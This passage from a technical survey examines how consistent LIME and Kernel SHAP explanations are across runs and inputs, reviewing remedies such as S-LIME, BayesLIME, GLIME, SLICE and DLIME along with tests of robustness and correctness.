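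The design also limits how high the similarity can rise. The run with 5,000 samples has its own random error, so even an explanation with unlimited samples would not match it exactly. For independent runs, the typical difference between two coefficients is proportional to √(1/n + 1/5,000). It falls by 39% between n = 1,000 and n = 4,000, but by only another 13% between 4,000 and 7,000. Some of the levelling off therefore comes from error in the 5,000-sample run, not from the explanations settling. Comparing several runs at each sample size would avoid this.

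Burger and colleagues used these results to argue that Sinha and colleagues (2021) greatly overestimated LIME's instability by using only 500 samples to test how it responds to changed texts. By the standard-error formula, the random error at n = 500 is 3.2 times as large as at n = 5,000, so much of the change that such a test detects could have appeared without altering the text. Burger and colleagues' own test of robustness to word substitutions used the unchanged texts as a baseline.

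### Recent models

Recent repeatability tests often use older networks. Telnoff and colleagues varied n from 100 to 8,000 when they explained predictions from ResNet-50, and Lindl and colleagues explained predictions from Inception V3, both 2015 designs. These results are useful for comparing regions or replacements, but they do not show how large σ is for newer image models.

For text, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) covers classifiers from BERT to Llama 70B, a large language model. Its main tests measured how much explanations change when the input changes. They used leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time without random masks, so the results for the larger models contain no sampling error from the explanation method and don't show how repeatable LIME would be on them.

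A smaller test compared leave-one-out with LIME on 180 BERT sentiment classifications. The top five words before and after the input changed had a Jaccard overlap of 0.513 for LIME and 0.549 for leave-one-out, or about 3.4 and 3.5 shared words. The paper concludes that the instability comes from the classifier's sensitivity to its input, not from the choice of explanation method. Leave-one-out's low overlap supports this. But the LIME figure combines the effects of the changed input and new random masks, and separating them would require a second LIME run on the unchanged text.

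### Random variation as a baseline

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, makes this separation for tabular data. He trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested whether replacing exact ages with broad age groups changes the explanations. He compared LIME and Kernel SHAP on the same 120 people in six conditions, which combined two ways of forming the age groups with three, five or ten groups.

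Before measuring the effect of the age groups, Patel ran each explanation method repeatedly on the original data and recorded how much the score for age changed when only the seed changed. He calls this amount the seed-noise floor. An effect below the floor is smaller than the difference a user would see between two runs of the same explanation.

Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its floor across the six conditions. LIME's score changed by more than its floor in only two conditions, both with three age groups, where the ratios were 3.2 and 1.15. Its change was about equal to the floor in one condition and well below it in the other three. Without the floor for comparison, all six of LIME's changes could have looked like effects of the age groups.

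There can be an effect even when the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seeds for the original and the grouped ages, so both explanations shared their random draws and part of the sampling error cancelled. The floor comes from comparing runs with different seeds, whose sampling errors don't cancel this way. Shared seeds are better for detecting a small effect, while different seeds show whether someone comparing two ordinary runs could notice it.

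LIME was less repeatable than Kernel SHAP. The median Spearman correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. The random change in the age score, as a share of all the scores, was five times as large for LIME. But the comparison was uneven, because LIME evaluated 5,000 altered inputs per explanation and Kernel SHAP evaluated 60,000 (1,500 masks with 40 different sets of replacement values each).

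Patel's results also show that rank correlation can miss changes in a feature's score. Even where Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by 59 times its random variation, the median correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. A user would see almost the same shortlist of features but get a different answer about how much age mattered.

The same check works for text and images. Suppose a user changes the replacement colour from black to grey, and a region's coefficient rises from 0.05 to 0.06. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, two runs with the same colour and different seeds would differ by at least 0.01 26% of the time, so one run per colour isn't enough to show that the colour matters. Running each colour with several seeds lets the user compare the difference between colours with the differences within each colour. Ten runs per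 colour would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.0089 to 0.0028, which is small enough to detect a change of 0.01 clearly.

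## Methods for making repeated runs agree

Using more samples makes repeated runs agree more closely, and so does averaging the results of several runs. Averaging ten runs of 1,000 samples is about as precise as one run of 10,000. With either method, the user doesn't know beforehand how many samples a particular input needs.

Some methods estimate how many samples are enough, and others get more information from the same number. A third group changes the features, what replaces removed features, or the source of the samples. These changes can alter the limit explanation, which runs approach as the number of samples grows, so the runs may agree better only because they now estimate something different.

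### Sampling until the features settle

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) illustrates the problem with a random forest trained on breast cancer data. The researchers used LIME to explain one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 samples and five reported features each time. LIME selected only three features consistently, and the order of those three changed between runs.

S-LIME chooses features with the lasso path, where they enter the surrogate one at a time. The next to enter is the feature most strongly correlated with the current residual. If two candidates are close, another run might choose the other one. S-LIME therefore accepts the leading candidate only if

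ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α √(2V/n)

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two candidates' estimated correlations with the residual. V is the variance that a single sample contributes to the difference, and α is the risk the user accepts that a repeat run would choose differently. For α = 5%, Z_α is 1.645. The factor of 2 appears because the present run and a repeat both have random error.

If the candidate fails, S-LIME calculates the p-value p of the comparison, raises the sample size to

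n′ = n (Z_α/Z_p)²

and starts the path again. A p-value of 0.2 requires 3.8 times as many samples, and a p-value of 0.4 requires 42 times as many. Two equally important features would never pass, so the user sets a maximum. When S-LIME reaches it, it completes the path once without testing.

In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, two regions whose coefficients differ by 0.02 would pass with about 1,100 samples. A difference of 0.005 would take about 17,300, even if the surrogate already accounted for every other region. S-LIME sensibly uses more queries where the order is in doubt, but an explanation with several nearly equal coefficients can require a very large number of them. Tan and colleagues describe the increase in computation time as substantial.

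The 5% risk applies to a single comparison, not the whole explanation. S-LIME compares only the top two candidates at each step, and it can repeat the test each time n increases, so a close comparison has several chances to pass. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the top candidate with every remaining feature, but they did not use it in their experiments because the simpler test was faster and did no worse. Neither version tests whether the coefficients agree. The LIME software doesn't use the lasso path by default, so a user has to change how it selects features before the test applies.

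### Intervals around the coefficients

BayesLIME reports a range for each coefficient instead of testing the selection. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) treat the classifier's output as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error, whose variance is larger for samples with low kernel weight. They start by assuming that the coefficients are probably near zero, then update this assumption using the classifier's outputs for the samples.

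The result is a probability distribution for each coefficient. Its centre is the coefficient that LIME would return from the same samples, because the initial assumption has the same effect as a ridge penalty of 1. Its spread gives a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the model's assumptions hold. In an example from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the intervals overlapped after 100 samples, so it was unclear which feature was most important. After 2,000 samples, one feature was clearly the most important.

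BayesLIME can also estimate the number of samples needed for a chosen precision. The user runs a small first batch, and the method calculates

n = 4s² / (π̄ (W/1.96)²)

where s² is the average weighted squared error of the first fit, π̄ is the average sample weight and W is the desired precision at 95%. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the centre to either end. With σ = 0.1 and equal weights, W = 0.01 requires about 1,540 samples. After a first batch of 200, the user would need about 1,340 more. An interval with a total width of 0.01 would take about 6,150.

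The formula assumes that each feature is kept or dropped by an independent fair coin flip, and text needs about one and a half times as many samples. The formula can also underestimate n when the kernel is narrow, because it leaves out the resulting fall in the effective sample size, as does the variance formula behind the CSI.

A further step, called focused sampling, chooses which masks to send to the classifier. It draws a batch of candidate masks, calculates the uncertainty of the current surrogate's prediction for each, and favours those with the highest uncertainty. It then queries the classifier on only the selected masks, refits the surrogate and repeats. Slack and colleagues report that it reached the desired precision up to twice as fast as ordinary random sampling.

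"Reliable Post hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability" tests BayesLIME and BayesSHAP on COMPAS, German credit records, MNIST and ImageNet, and reports that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. The paper defines stability as agreement between explanations of slightly different inputs, so this figure measures robustness rather than agreement between repeated runs. Given the same samples, BayesLIME and LIME produce the same coefficients, so BayesLIME can improve repeatability only by taking more samples or choosing them better.

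### Prior knowledge

BayLIME (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) changes the coefficients by combining the estimate from the samples with the user's prior belief, weighting each by its precision. Suppose a user expects a region's coefficient to be 0.10 and gives this belief as much weight as 1,000 samples. If the estimate from samples alone would converge to 0.02, the combined estimate after 1,000 samples is on average (0.10 + 0.02)/2 = 0.06.

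Half of that estimate comes from the prior, which is the same in every run, so the standard error also halves, from 0.0063 to 0.0032 if σ is 0.1. Repeated runs therefore agree twice as closely, but the value they agree on is three times too large. The bias falls to 0.008 after 9,000 samples and approaches zero as the number of samples grows, but with that many samples the prior also has little effect on repeatability. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists bias from incorrect priors as BayLIME's main limitation.

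For images, the prior can come from Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from a network's internal activations. Someone who can only query the classifier can't see those activations and needs another source for the prior. Without any prior, BayLIME behaves like LIME.

### Moving the kernel weight into the draw

LIME draws masks without regard to distance and then gives the distant ones little weight, but the classifier still has to process them. Tan and colleagues' GLIME instead draws each mask in proportion to its weight and counts all samples equally. If LIME would draw a mask 100 times with a weight of 0.2, GLIME would draw it 20 times with a weight of 1.

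This keeps the limit explanation. If P(z) is LIME's probability of drawing mask z, the weighted loss is, on average,

Σ P(z) π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² = Z × Σ P̃(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for the mask, Z is the average weight and P̃(z) = P(z)π(z)/Z is the new probability. Multiplying a loss by the constant Z does not change which coefficients minimise it. An exact match would also require multiplying the ridge penalty by 1/Z. In the software, the penalty stays at 1 while the loss grows with n, so it disappears from the limit in both methods. In a finite run, GLIME's coefficients shrink less because the total sample weight is larger.

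Building LIME's weights into the sampling distribution can help most when the weights are very uneven. In the earlier 50-region example, which used the software's cosine distance, the effective sample size at the default width was already about 950 out of 1,000, so the change would hardly help. At a width of 0.1, it would raise the effective sample size from 250 to 1,000, halving the standard error. At 0.05, the increase would be from 1 to 1,000, with samples typically missing about 15 regions.

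Tan and colleagues used a much steeper kernel, which multiplies the weight by e^(−1/ν²) for every region removed. Because this factor is the same for each removal, regions are still removed independently, now each with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/ν²)). They tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, with ResNet-18 and a small Swin Transformer. They kept the superpixels fixed, explained each photograph with ten seeds and compared the top 20 regions. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap and, for a 50-region image, the calculated number of regions removed. ALIME, a 2019 method by Shankaranarayana and Runje, weights samples by their distance in the internal representation of a separate network.

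| Kernel width | Regions removed per sample | GLIME, 128 samples | GLIME, 1,024 samples | ALIME, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 24.5 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.640 |

Neither method's score is very informative in the first row, which has the most impressive result, with LIME's overlap only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. At that width, GLIME should almost never remove anything. Under the published formula, a run of 1,024 samples has a 0.6% chance of containing even one altered image, and ten runs on copies of the same photograph would agree automatically. GLIME's reported overlap rises slightly with the sample size, which identical images could not produce, so the code may differ from the formula. LIME's low score is uninformative because the steep kernel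 gives significant weight only to the original image.

In the other rows, at a kernel width of 0.5, about 40% of GLIME's samples are intact and most of the rest lack one or two regions, yet the runs shared about 17 of their top 20 regions. At a width of 5, GLIME's sampling is close to LIME's, which keeps or removes each region with equal probability, and the runs shared about 16. GLIME therefore makes narrow kernels usable but does not remove the ordinary sampling error.

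Two further tests fit this account. LIME became more repeatable at narrow widths when Tan and colleagues gave all samples equal weight, but removing the ridge penalty helped only a little. They attribute this to the regression being almost impossible to solve when nearly all the weights are close to zero. On 100 IMDB reviews classified by DistilBERT, GLIME was more repeatable than LIME across the widths and sample sizes they tried, especially at narrow widths.

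Tan and colleagues also claim that GLIME converges exponentially faster than LIME when the regression includes a penalty. They compare the sample sizes they proved sufficient for convergence. GLIME's grows with d⁵, while LIME's contains the factor 2^(8d), which exceeds 10¹²⁰ for 50 regions. Their appendix gives the factor as 2^(4d) for the same theorem, or about 10⁶⁰. Neither figure shows that LIME needs so many samples. Garreau and Mardaoui proved a bound for images that grows only with d⁷, though without a penalty and with a different kernel. Because the upper bound for LIME is looser than the one for GLIME, comparing them does not establish how much faster GLIME is.

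The GLIME-Gauss variant adds random noise to the input instead of removing regions. With 1,024 samples, its overlap was about 0.91 at every width. It needs no replacement for removed regions, but its limit explanation differs because its coefficients describe the effect of slightly changing a region, not of removing it.

### Paired masks and leverage scores

Kernel SHAP can be made more repeatable without extra queries by drawing each mask together with its opposite, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask removes. Both masks have the same weight, because the weight formula does not change when the number of kept features, s, and the number of removed features, d − s, are swapped. The regression's coefficients then depend only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair.

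Taking the difference between the classifier's outputs for a mask and its opposite cancels interactions between two features. If a mask records a kept feature as +1 and a removed one as −1, an interaction between two features, apart from their separate effects, is a multiple of the product of their entries. The opposite mask flips both signs, so the product stays the same and drops out of the difference.

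The two-word review has only two such pairs. In one, the output is 0.90 with both words and 0.35 with neither, so the two scores must add up to 0.55. In the other, the output is 0.80 with only "great" and 0.40 with only "fun", so the score for "great" must be 0.40 higher. The scores are therefore 0.475 for "great" and 0.075 for "fun", which match the limit explanation however often a run draws each pair. When masks were drawn separately, runs that missed one of the four produced different scores.

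Pairing does not cancel interactions among three features, because flipping three signs also flips their product. It can raise the standard error by a factor of up to √2, since n queries provide only n/2 differences. The standard errors below are for a detector that needs several features to be present together, with 1,000 equally weighted coin-flip samples.

| Features required together | Standard error, separate masks | Standard error, paired masks |
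|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0112 |
| 5 | 0.0101 | 0.0093 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Pairing each random mask with its opposite leaves the limit unchanged because both have the same distribution. LIME for images could use pairs too, but its distance weights weaken the cancellation. At the default kernel width, a mask that removes 18 of 50 regions has a weight of 0.73, and its opposite has a weight of 0.28.

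Leverage-score sampling changes how often Kernel SHAP draws each mask size. A sample's leverage measures how strongly the fit depends on that sample's output. In the regression over all masks, a mask that keeps s of d features has leverage 1/C(d, s). There are C(d, s) such masks, so the leverages for each size from 1 to d − 1 sum to 1.

Drawing masks in proportion to leverage therefore means picking the number of kept features, s, uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then picking s features at random. Stratified sampling for LIME draws masks in almost the same way. Under leverage sampling, the fit weights each sample by 1/(s(d − s)), which restores Kernel SHAP's relative weighting of the masks, so the estimates converge to the same limit.

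An alternative is to draw masks in proportion to their Kernel SHAP weights and give them equal weight in the fit. With 50 features, only 14% of the samples would remove between 18 and 32 features, compared with 31% under leverage sampling. Leverage sampling also gives every sample the same influence on the fit. Under the alternative, masks that remove half the features would be rare, but each would affect the fit about 13 times as much as a mask that removes one.

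Whether this improves repeatability depends on which mask sizes the surrogate fits badly. If its errors are equally large at all mask sizes, the two schemes are equally precise for 50 features. But the errors are often larger at intermediate sizes, because Kernel SHAP forces the surrogate to match the model's output exactly on the full and empty inputs. If the squared error grows in proportion to s(d − s), leverage sampling reaches the same precision with 36% fewer samples.

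### Dropping superpixels that change sign

When a superpixel's coefficient is near zero, its sign can change between runs, so the superpixel appears to support the prediction in one run and oppose it in another. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) removes such superpixels from the explanation and replaces LIME's fill for hidden superpixels with a blur.

SLICE first runs the classifier on a set of altered images. It then resamples these results with replacement and fits a surrogate, 10,000 times over, which shows how the coefficients might vary without further queries. For each superpixel, it estimates the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the coefficient is positive or negative, and calculates the sign entropy:

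H = −p₊ log₂ p₊ − p₋ log₂ p₋

H is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely. SLICE drops every superpixel with H above 0, stops altering those regions and repeats the process until the signs of the rest are stable. This removed every superpixel in only one of 200 image-network pairs.

A threshold of zero is strict, because a coefficient must lie roughly four standard errors from zero to have the same sign in all 10,000 fits. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, this threshold would exclude most regions with coefficients below 0.025. A region may therefore be missing from the explanation only because the run was too short to determine the sign of its coefficient.

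SLICE tries several blur strengths and keeps the one that gives the surrogate the highest adjusted R², which is R² with a deduction for the number of features. In Bora and colleagues' example, the blur's standard deviation ranges from 0.1 to 1 pixel, which is very mild. They want the blur to affect the output enough to fit a surrogate but keep the image close to the original.

They explained 50 pet photographs and 50 from PASCAL VOC, a general collection, with Inception V3 and ResNet-50. They ran each method 20 times per image and scored the runs from 0 to 1. The score combines the sign entropy with a rank-biased overlap that depends mostly on the first-ranked superpixel. The supplement to *SLICE* gives the median gain over each alternative:

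| Images and network | Over LIME | Over BayLIME | Over the blur alone | Over dropping superpixels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, Inception V3 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| VOC, Inception V3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

SLICE was far more repeatable than LIME, but most of the gain came from the blur. With the blur in place, dropping superpixels added about 0.2 to the score for Inception V3 and almost nothing for ResNet-50. The score also favours SLICE, because it penalises sign changes and SLICE discards the superpixels whose sign changes. BayLIME, which used Grad-CAM as its prior, seems to have improved on LIME in three of the four combinations, though by much less than SLICE did.

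A mild blur makes runs agree because it shrinks the interactions between regions more than it shrinks each region's own effect. If the classifier responds smoothly and every change to the image becomes a tenth as large, each region's own effect falls to about a tenth, but an interaction between two regions depends on both changes and falls to about a hundredth. Since interactions cause the sampling error, the coefficients become about ten times as precise relative to their size.

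But with enough samples, SLICE converges to a different explanation from LIME's. Its coefficients measure the effect of slightly blurring a region, which may barely change the classifier's output, whereas LIME is meant to measure the effect of removing the region. SLICE was also slower, taking 89 seconds per image with Inception V3 and 45 with ResNet-50, compared with 19 and 12 for LIME.

### Masks chosen by rule

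*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, March 2025) proposes replacing random image masks with a fixed procedure. The method first removes each superpixel on its own and runs the classifier. It keeps the sample if the probability of the class stays above a threshold. Otherwise, it discards the sample and never removes that superpixel again. It then extends each remaining mask by removing one more neighbouring superpixel, applies the same threshold, and continues to a chosen depth. It fits the surrogate only to the samples that pass.

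MindfulLIME uses the threshold to exclude unnatural images, on the assumption that low confidence indicates one. But removing an important region also lowers confidence. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the threshold is 0.79, as it was for pneumothorax in the experiments. Removing region A lowers the probability to 0.60, and removing region B lowers it to 0.85. MindfulLIME discards the sample without A and keeps the one without B. Region A is then present in every remaining sample, so the surrogate cannot estimate its effect and the ridge penalty sets its coefficient to zero. Region B gets a positive score although it matters less.

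The other thresholds were lower, from 0.16 to 0.44, so this may not happen often. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar report that MindfulLIME's top regions were closer than LIME's to the areas radiologists had marked. Still, the limit explanation differs from LIME's, because the classifier's output determines which samples are used to fit the surrogate.

The MindfulLIME paper tested stability by explaining 200 chest X-rays ten times each, with Inception V3 as the classifier. MindfulLIME achieved 100% stability, while LIME remained unstable with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 samples. The paper defines stability as the overlap between an explanation and the radiologists' boxes, averaged over ten runs. By that definition, 100% would require the regions to match the boxes perfectly, so the figure makes more sense as agreement between runs. A procedure without random draws gives the same explanation on every run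 by design, so the result adds little.

| Superpixels | LIME, 1,000 samples | MindfulLIME, depth 2 | MindfulLIME, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 (SLIC) | 12 seconds | 173 samples, 15 seconds | 1,183 samples, 92 seconds |
| 66 (quickshift) | 12 seconds | 261 samples, 22 seconds | 3,275 samples, 258 seconds |
| 158 (Felzenszwalb) | 14 seconds | 834 samples, 69 seconds | 17,836 samples, 1,763 seconds |

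At depth 2, MindfulLIME used fewer samples than LIME but took longer. The number of combinations grows quickly with finer segmentation, and the slowest setting took almost half an hour per image.

### Fixed seeds

The simplest way to make LIME return the same explanation every time is to fix the random seed. The program then draws the same masks, so the classifier gives the same outputs and the fit returns the same coefficients, with the same errors. In the earlier example of two regions with a true gap of 0.005, 29% of seeds give the wrong order. A user who fixes one of those seeds will see the wrong order in every run.

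A fixed seed is still worth recording because it lets others reproduce a published explanation exactly. But fixing the seed hides any variation between runs that would warn users the explanation is unstable. Users can also try several seeds and report the explanation they like best. Comparing the explanations from several seeds before publishing one shows whether the choice of seed matters.

### Neighbours from the training data

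DLIME, by Zafar and Khan (2019), avoids random draws by using the training data as the samples. It groups the rows by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. It then uses the input's nearest neighbours to assign the input to a cluster, and fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs on the rows of that cluster.

DLIME has no random step, so repeated runs are identical as long as the training data and settings stay the same. Unlike fixing a seed, this method also changes the explanation, which now describes how the outputs vary among real cases in the cluster. The coefficients therefore depend on which cases the dataset contains, and collecting more data can move the cluster's boundaries. Tan and colleagues warn that the result may be a poor local approximation and that DLIME risks overfitting. For instance,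 a cluster of 30 rows cannot determine 50 coefficients.

DLIME also needs columns that mean the same thing in every row, as blood pressure does in a table of patients, so that a linear model can relate their values to the outputs. Superpixels don't correspond in this way, since the seventh may cover a dog's ear in one photograph and a patch of sky in another. Words recur across texts, but most words in one review are missing from most others, and a neighbouring review differs in many words at once. DLIME is therefore practical mainly for tabular data, and only for people who have the training set.

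### The remedies compared

Methods that don't change the explanation that runs converge to as samples increase can often be combined, since they affect different steps. For example, Kernel SHAP can draw paired masks in proportion to their leverage. BayesLIME's interval would need a new formula to work with paired masks, because the two outputs in a pair are not independent.

| Method | What it changes | Limit explanation | Extra cost | Data |
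|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Number of samples | Unchanged | Queries until the selection settles or reaches a maximum | Simulated and real tabular data |
| BayesLIME | Number of samples; adds intervals | Unchanged | Queries until the interval is narrow enough | Tabular data, MNIST, ImageNet |
| BayLIME | Pulls coefficients towards a prior | Unchanged, but finite runs can be biased | Obtaining the prior | Pets, PASCAL VOC |
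| GLIME | Draws masks in proportion to kernel weight | Unchanged, apart from the ridge penalty | None | ImageNet, IMDB |
| Paired masks | Draws each mask with its opposite | Unchanged | None | Worked examples |
| Leverage scores | Draws every mask size equally often | Unchanged | None | Worked examples |
| SLICE | Drops superpixels and blurs regions | Changed | About four to five times LIME's running time | Pets, PASCAL VOC |
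| MindfulLIME | Selects masks by rule | Changed | Longer running time, especially with many regions | Chest X-rays |
| Fixed seed | Repeats the same draw | Unchanged, but the run's error stays | None | Any |
| DLIME | Uses training rows as samples | Changed | Access to the training data | Tabular data |

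## Whether a repeatable explanation is also robust and correct

An explanation can be repeatable and robust without being correct. Suppose a program explains every classification of a photograph by giving the highest score to the middle of the image. Its explanations are repeatable because it makes no random draws, and robust because nearly identical photographs get identical explanations. But it never queries the classifier, so its scores contain no information about why the classifier made a prediction.

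Conversely, LIME runs with few samples can give different coefficients even if those coefficients average out to the right values. More samples would make the coefficients agree, but robustness and correctness need separate tests.

### How far an explanation moves when the input changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured robustness as the largest change in an explanation per unit of change in the input:

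L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. If two inputs are 0.05 apart and their scores are 0.10 apart, the ratio is 2. A low ratio means the explanation is robust. The program that always picks the middle of the image gets 0, the best possible ratio.

In a two-dimensional example, LIME's and SHAP's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between some neighbouring points for a small neural network. On MNIST digits, small changes to the image affected every method tested, and LIME most of all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's greater sensitivity to its superpixels. Hryniewska and colleagues also note that noise can change how the segmentation algorithm divides the image, so that LIME no longer scores the same regions.

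Random sampling probably also raised LIME's ratios. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, two runs on the same image typically differ by 0.0089 in each coefficient, or by 0.063 across all 50 coefficients. This error alone produces a ratio of about 0.6 if the two images are 0.1 apart, and about 6 if they are 0.01 apart, even if their limit explanations are identical. Searching for the largest ratio also favours comparisons with large random error. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no comparison with repeated runs on an unchanged input, so their LIME results do not separate poor robustness from poor repeatability.

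However, sampling error cannot be the whole explanation. They also altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a ResNet's probability for the predicted breed moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet a gradient-based heatmap changed markedly. That method uses no random sampling.

### Word substitutions

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small numerical change, so Burger and colleagues replaced a few words in each text with words of similar meaning and required the predicted class to stay the same. They then counted how many top features remained at the top. As a baseline, they reran LIME on the unchanged text. The table averages their results for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

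| Dataset | Features compared | Kept after a new run | Kept after random substitutions | Kept after targeted substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Top 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| S2D symptom descriptions | Top 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| GB short posts | Top 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

Targeted substitutions, chosen to change the explanation as much as possible, clearly changed it more than a new run did. In one symptom description, two of them moved "joint" from third place to 11th, although the predicted diagnosis stayed the same. But on IMDB, 17 of the 27 percentage points lost would also have been lost in a new run on the unchanged text. Random substitutions there changed the explanation little more than a new run did.

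The extra loss from targeted substitutions may also include some sampling error, because choosing the substitution with the lowest similarity favours those whose random draws happened to produce an unusual explanation. Rerunning LIME on the final texts with different seeds would show how much of the change remains.

### How the similarity measure changes the result

These percentages reflect only which features stay at the top. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, warn that an overly sensitive similarity measure exaggerates instability, while a coarse one hides it. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give an example in which the similarity between the same two explanations ranges from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

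They also tested 50 texts for each combination of dataset, measure and threshold, using DistilBERT as the classifier. The last two columns show how often word substitutions pushed the similarity below 50%. Weighted measures give more influence to features with large coefficients. In rank-biased overlap, a lower value of the setting p puts more emphasis on the top of the list.

| Similarity measure | Similarity in the example | GB texts below 50% | S2D texts below 50% |
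|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.90 | 0% | 2% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 40% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 7% | 8% |
| Jaccard | 0.72 | 88% | 98% |
| Weighted Spearman | 0.50 | 43% | 60% |
| Spearman | 0.50 | 83% | 92% |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.48 | 74% | 72% |
| Kendall | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

A researcher could therefore report that LIME almost never fails this test or that it always does. Burger and colleagues conclude that the Kendall result mostly reflects LIME's variation between runs. Their formula is stricter than the usual Kendall measure because it counts every position where the two lists contain different words. If a new word enters at the top and pushes the others down one place, every position differs and the similarity is zero.

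Standard measures also treat synonyms as unrelated. In the example, "vomit" ranked third with a score of 0.35, and after the substitution "puked" ranked third with 0.34. A reader would see almost the same explanation, but the measures count one word as lost and another as new. The 2025 paper therefore proposes giving partial credit for words with similar meanings.

### When the explanation should change

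A classifier can give two similar inputs the same prediction for different reasons. Suppose two complaints differ by one word, and the classifier gives each a 0.9 probability of being urgent, relying on "refund" in the first and "delivery" in the second. An explanation method that highlights the same word in both is robust but wrong about at least one of them.

An example from the 2024 paper may be such a case. Replacing "play tennis" with "toy tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first and raised its score from 0.04 to 3.04. The scores for "dogs" and "balls" barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.68 and from 2.10 to 2.22. Sampling error is unlikely to change one word's score so much and the others so little. The classifier may really have relied more on "tennis" in the altered text, which also has a different meaning. Deleting "tennis" from both versions and comparing how much the classifier's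 output drops would help check this.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection themselves and reply that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a classifier needs to see everything that affects its output, including background noise that matters in one image but not in the next. Someone trying to understand what the classifier models needs to know which features it uses consistently. For that purpose, they argue, an explanation may have to be more robust than the classifier. But such an explanation describes how the classifier usually behaves on nearby inputs and may leave out the reason for the prediction in question.

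The two demands conflict less when the classifier's output varies smoothly with its input. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a limit on how fast exact Shapley values can change. In the simplest case, the classifier's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, and the list of d Shapley values then changes by at most 2√d × L. Each value is an average of differences between two outputs, so it can change by at most 2L, and combining d such values into one distance multiplies this limit by √d.

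With 50 features, the upper bound is about 14L, so the explanation can still change much faster than the output. The same argument covers LIME's limit explanation for images if all samples have equal weight and both images use the same superpixels and fill colour. The argument no longer applies if the superpixel borders move, which is a particular problem for noisy images.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a related result for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs. The limit in this result is the classifier's steepest slope divided by twice the standard deviation of the perturbations. If the steepest slope is 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a limit of 2, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a limit of 10. Larger perturbations therefore guarantee more robustness, but the explanation then averages over inputs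 further from the original. That average can have the wrong sign for the original input, as the "sick" example showed for kernel width.

### Classifiers with known features

The most direct test of correctness uses a classifier whose relevant features are already known. The 2016 LIME experiments applied this test to models limited to ten words, and the proofs for word and shape detectors are a mathematical version of it.

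*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares LIME, SHAP and a method called LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough that each feature's contribution is known. LIME's scores were closest to the known contributions, but its explanations were the least robust of the three.

Abrupt changes in the classifier are unlikely to explain LIME's poor robustness here, since logistic regression responds smoothly to its inputs. However, the robustness test was fairly rough. One of its measures used only three noisy copies of each input, with noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the copies were not necessarily close to the original.

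An explanation method that works on simple models may still fail on a large network with many interactions between features. Experimenters can test a more complicated classifier by planting a shortcut in its training data, such as snow behind the wolves, but they know only that one feature of those the classifier uses.

Even when the relevant features are known, there may be no single correct score. For the earlier classifier that requires three words together, the effect of removing one word is 1, its Shapley value is 1/3 and its text LIME coefficient is about 0.3. Each number correctly measures a different effect. The test can check whether LIME selects the right words, but to check their scores, the researcher must decide which effect they should measure.

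### Deleting and inserting the top features

The deletion and insertion tests described earlier for documents remove or restore the highest-scoring features. They don't require a known correct explanation and, unlike a repeatability test, they compare the explanation with the classifier's behaviour.

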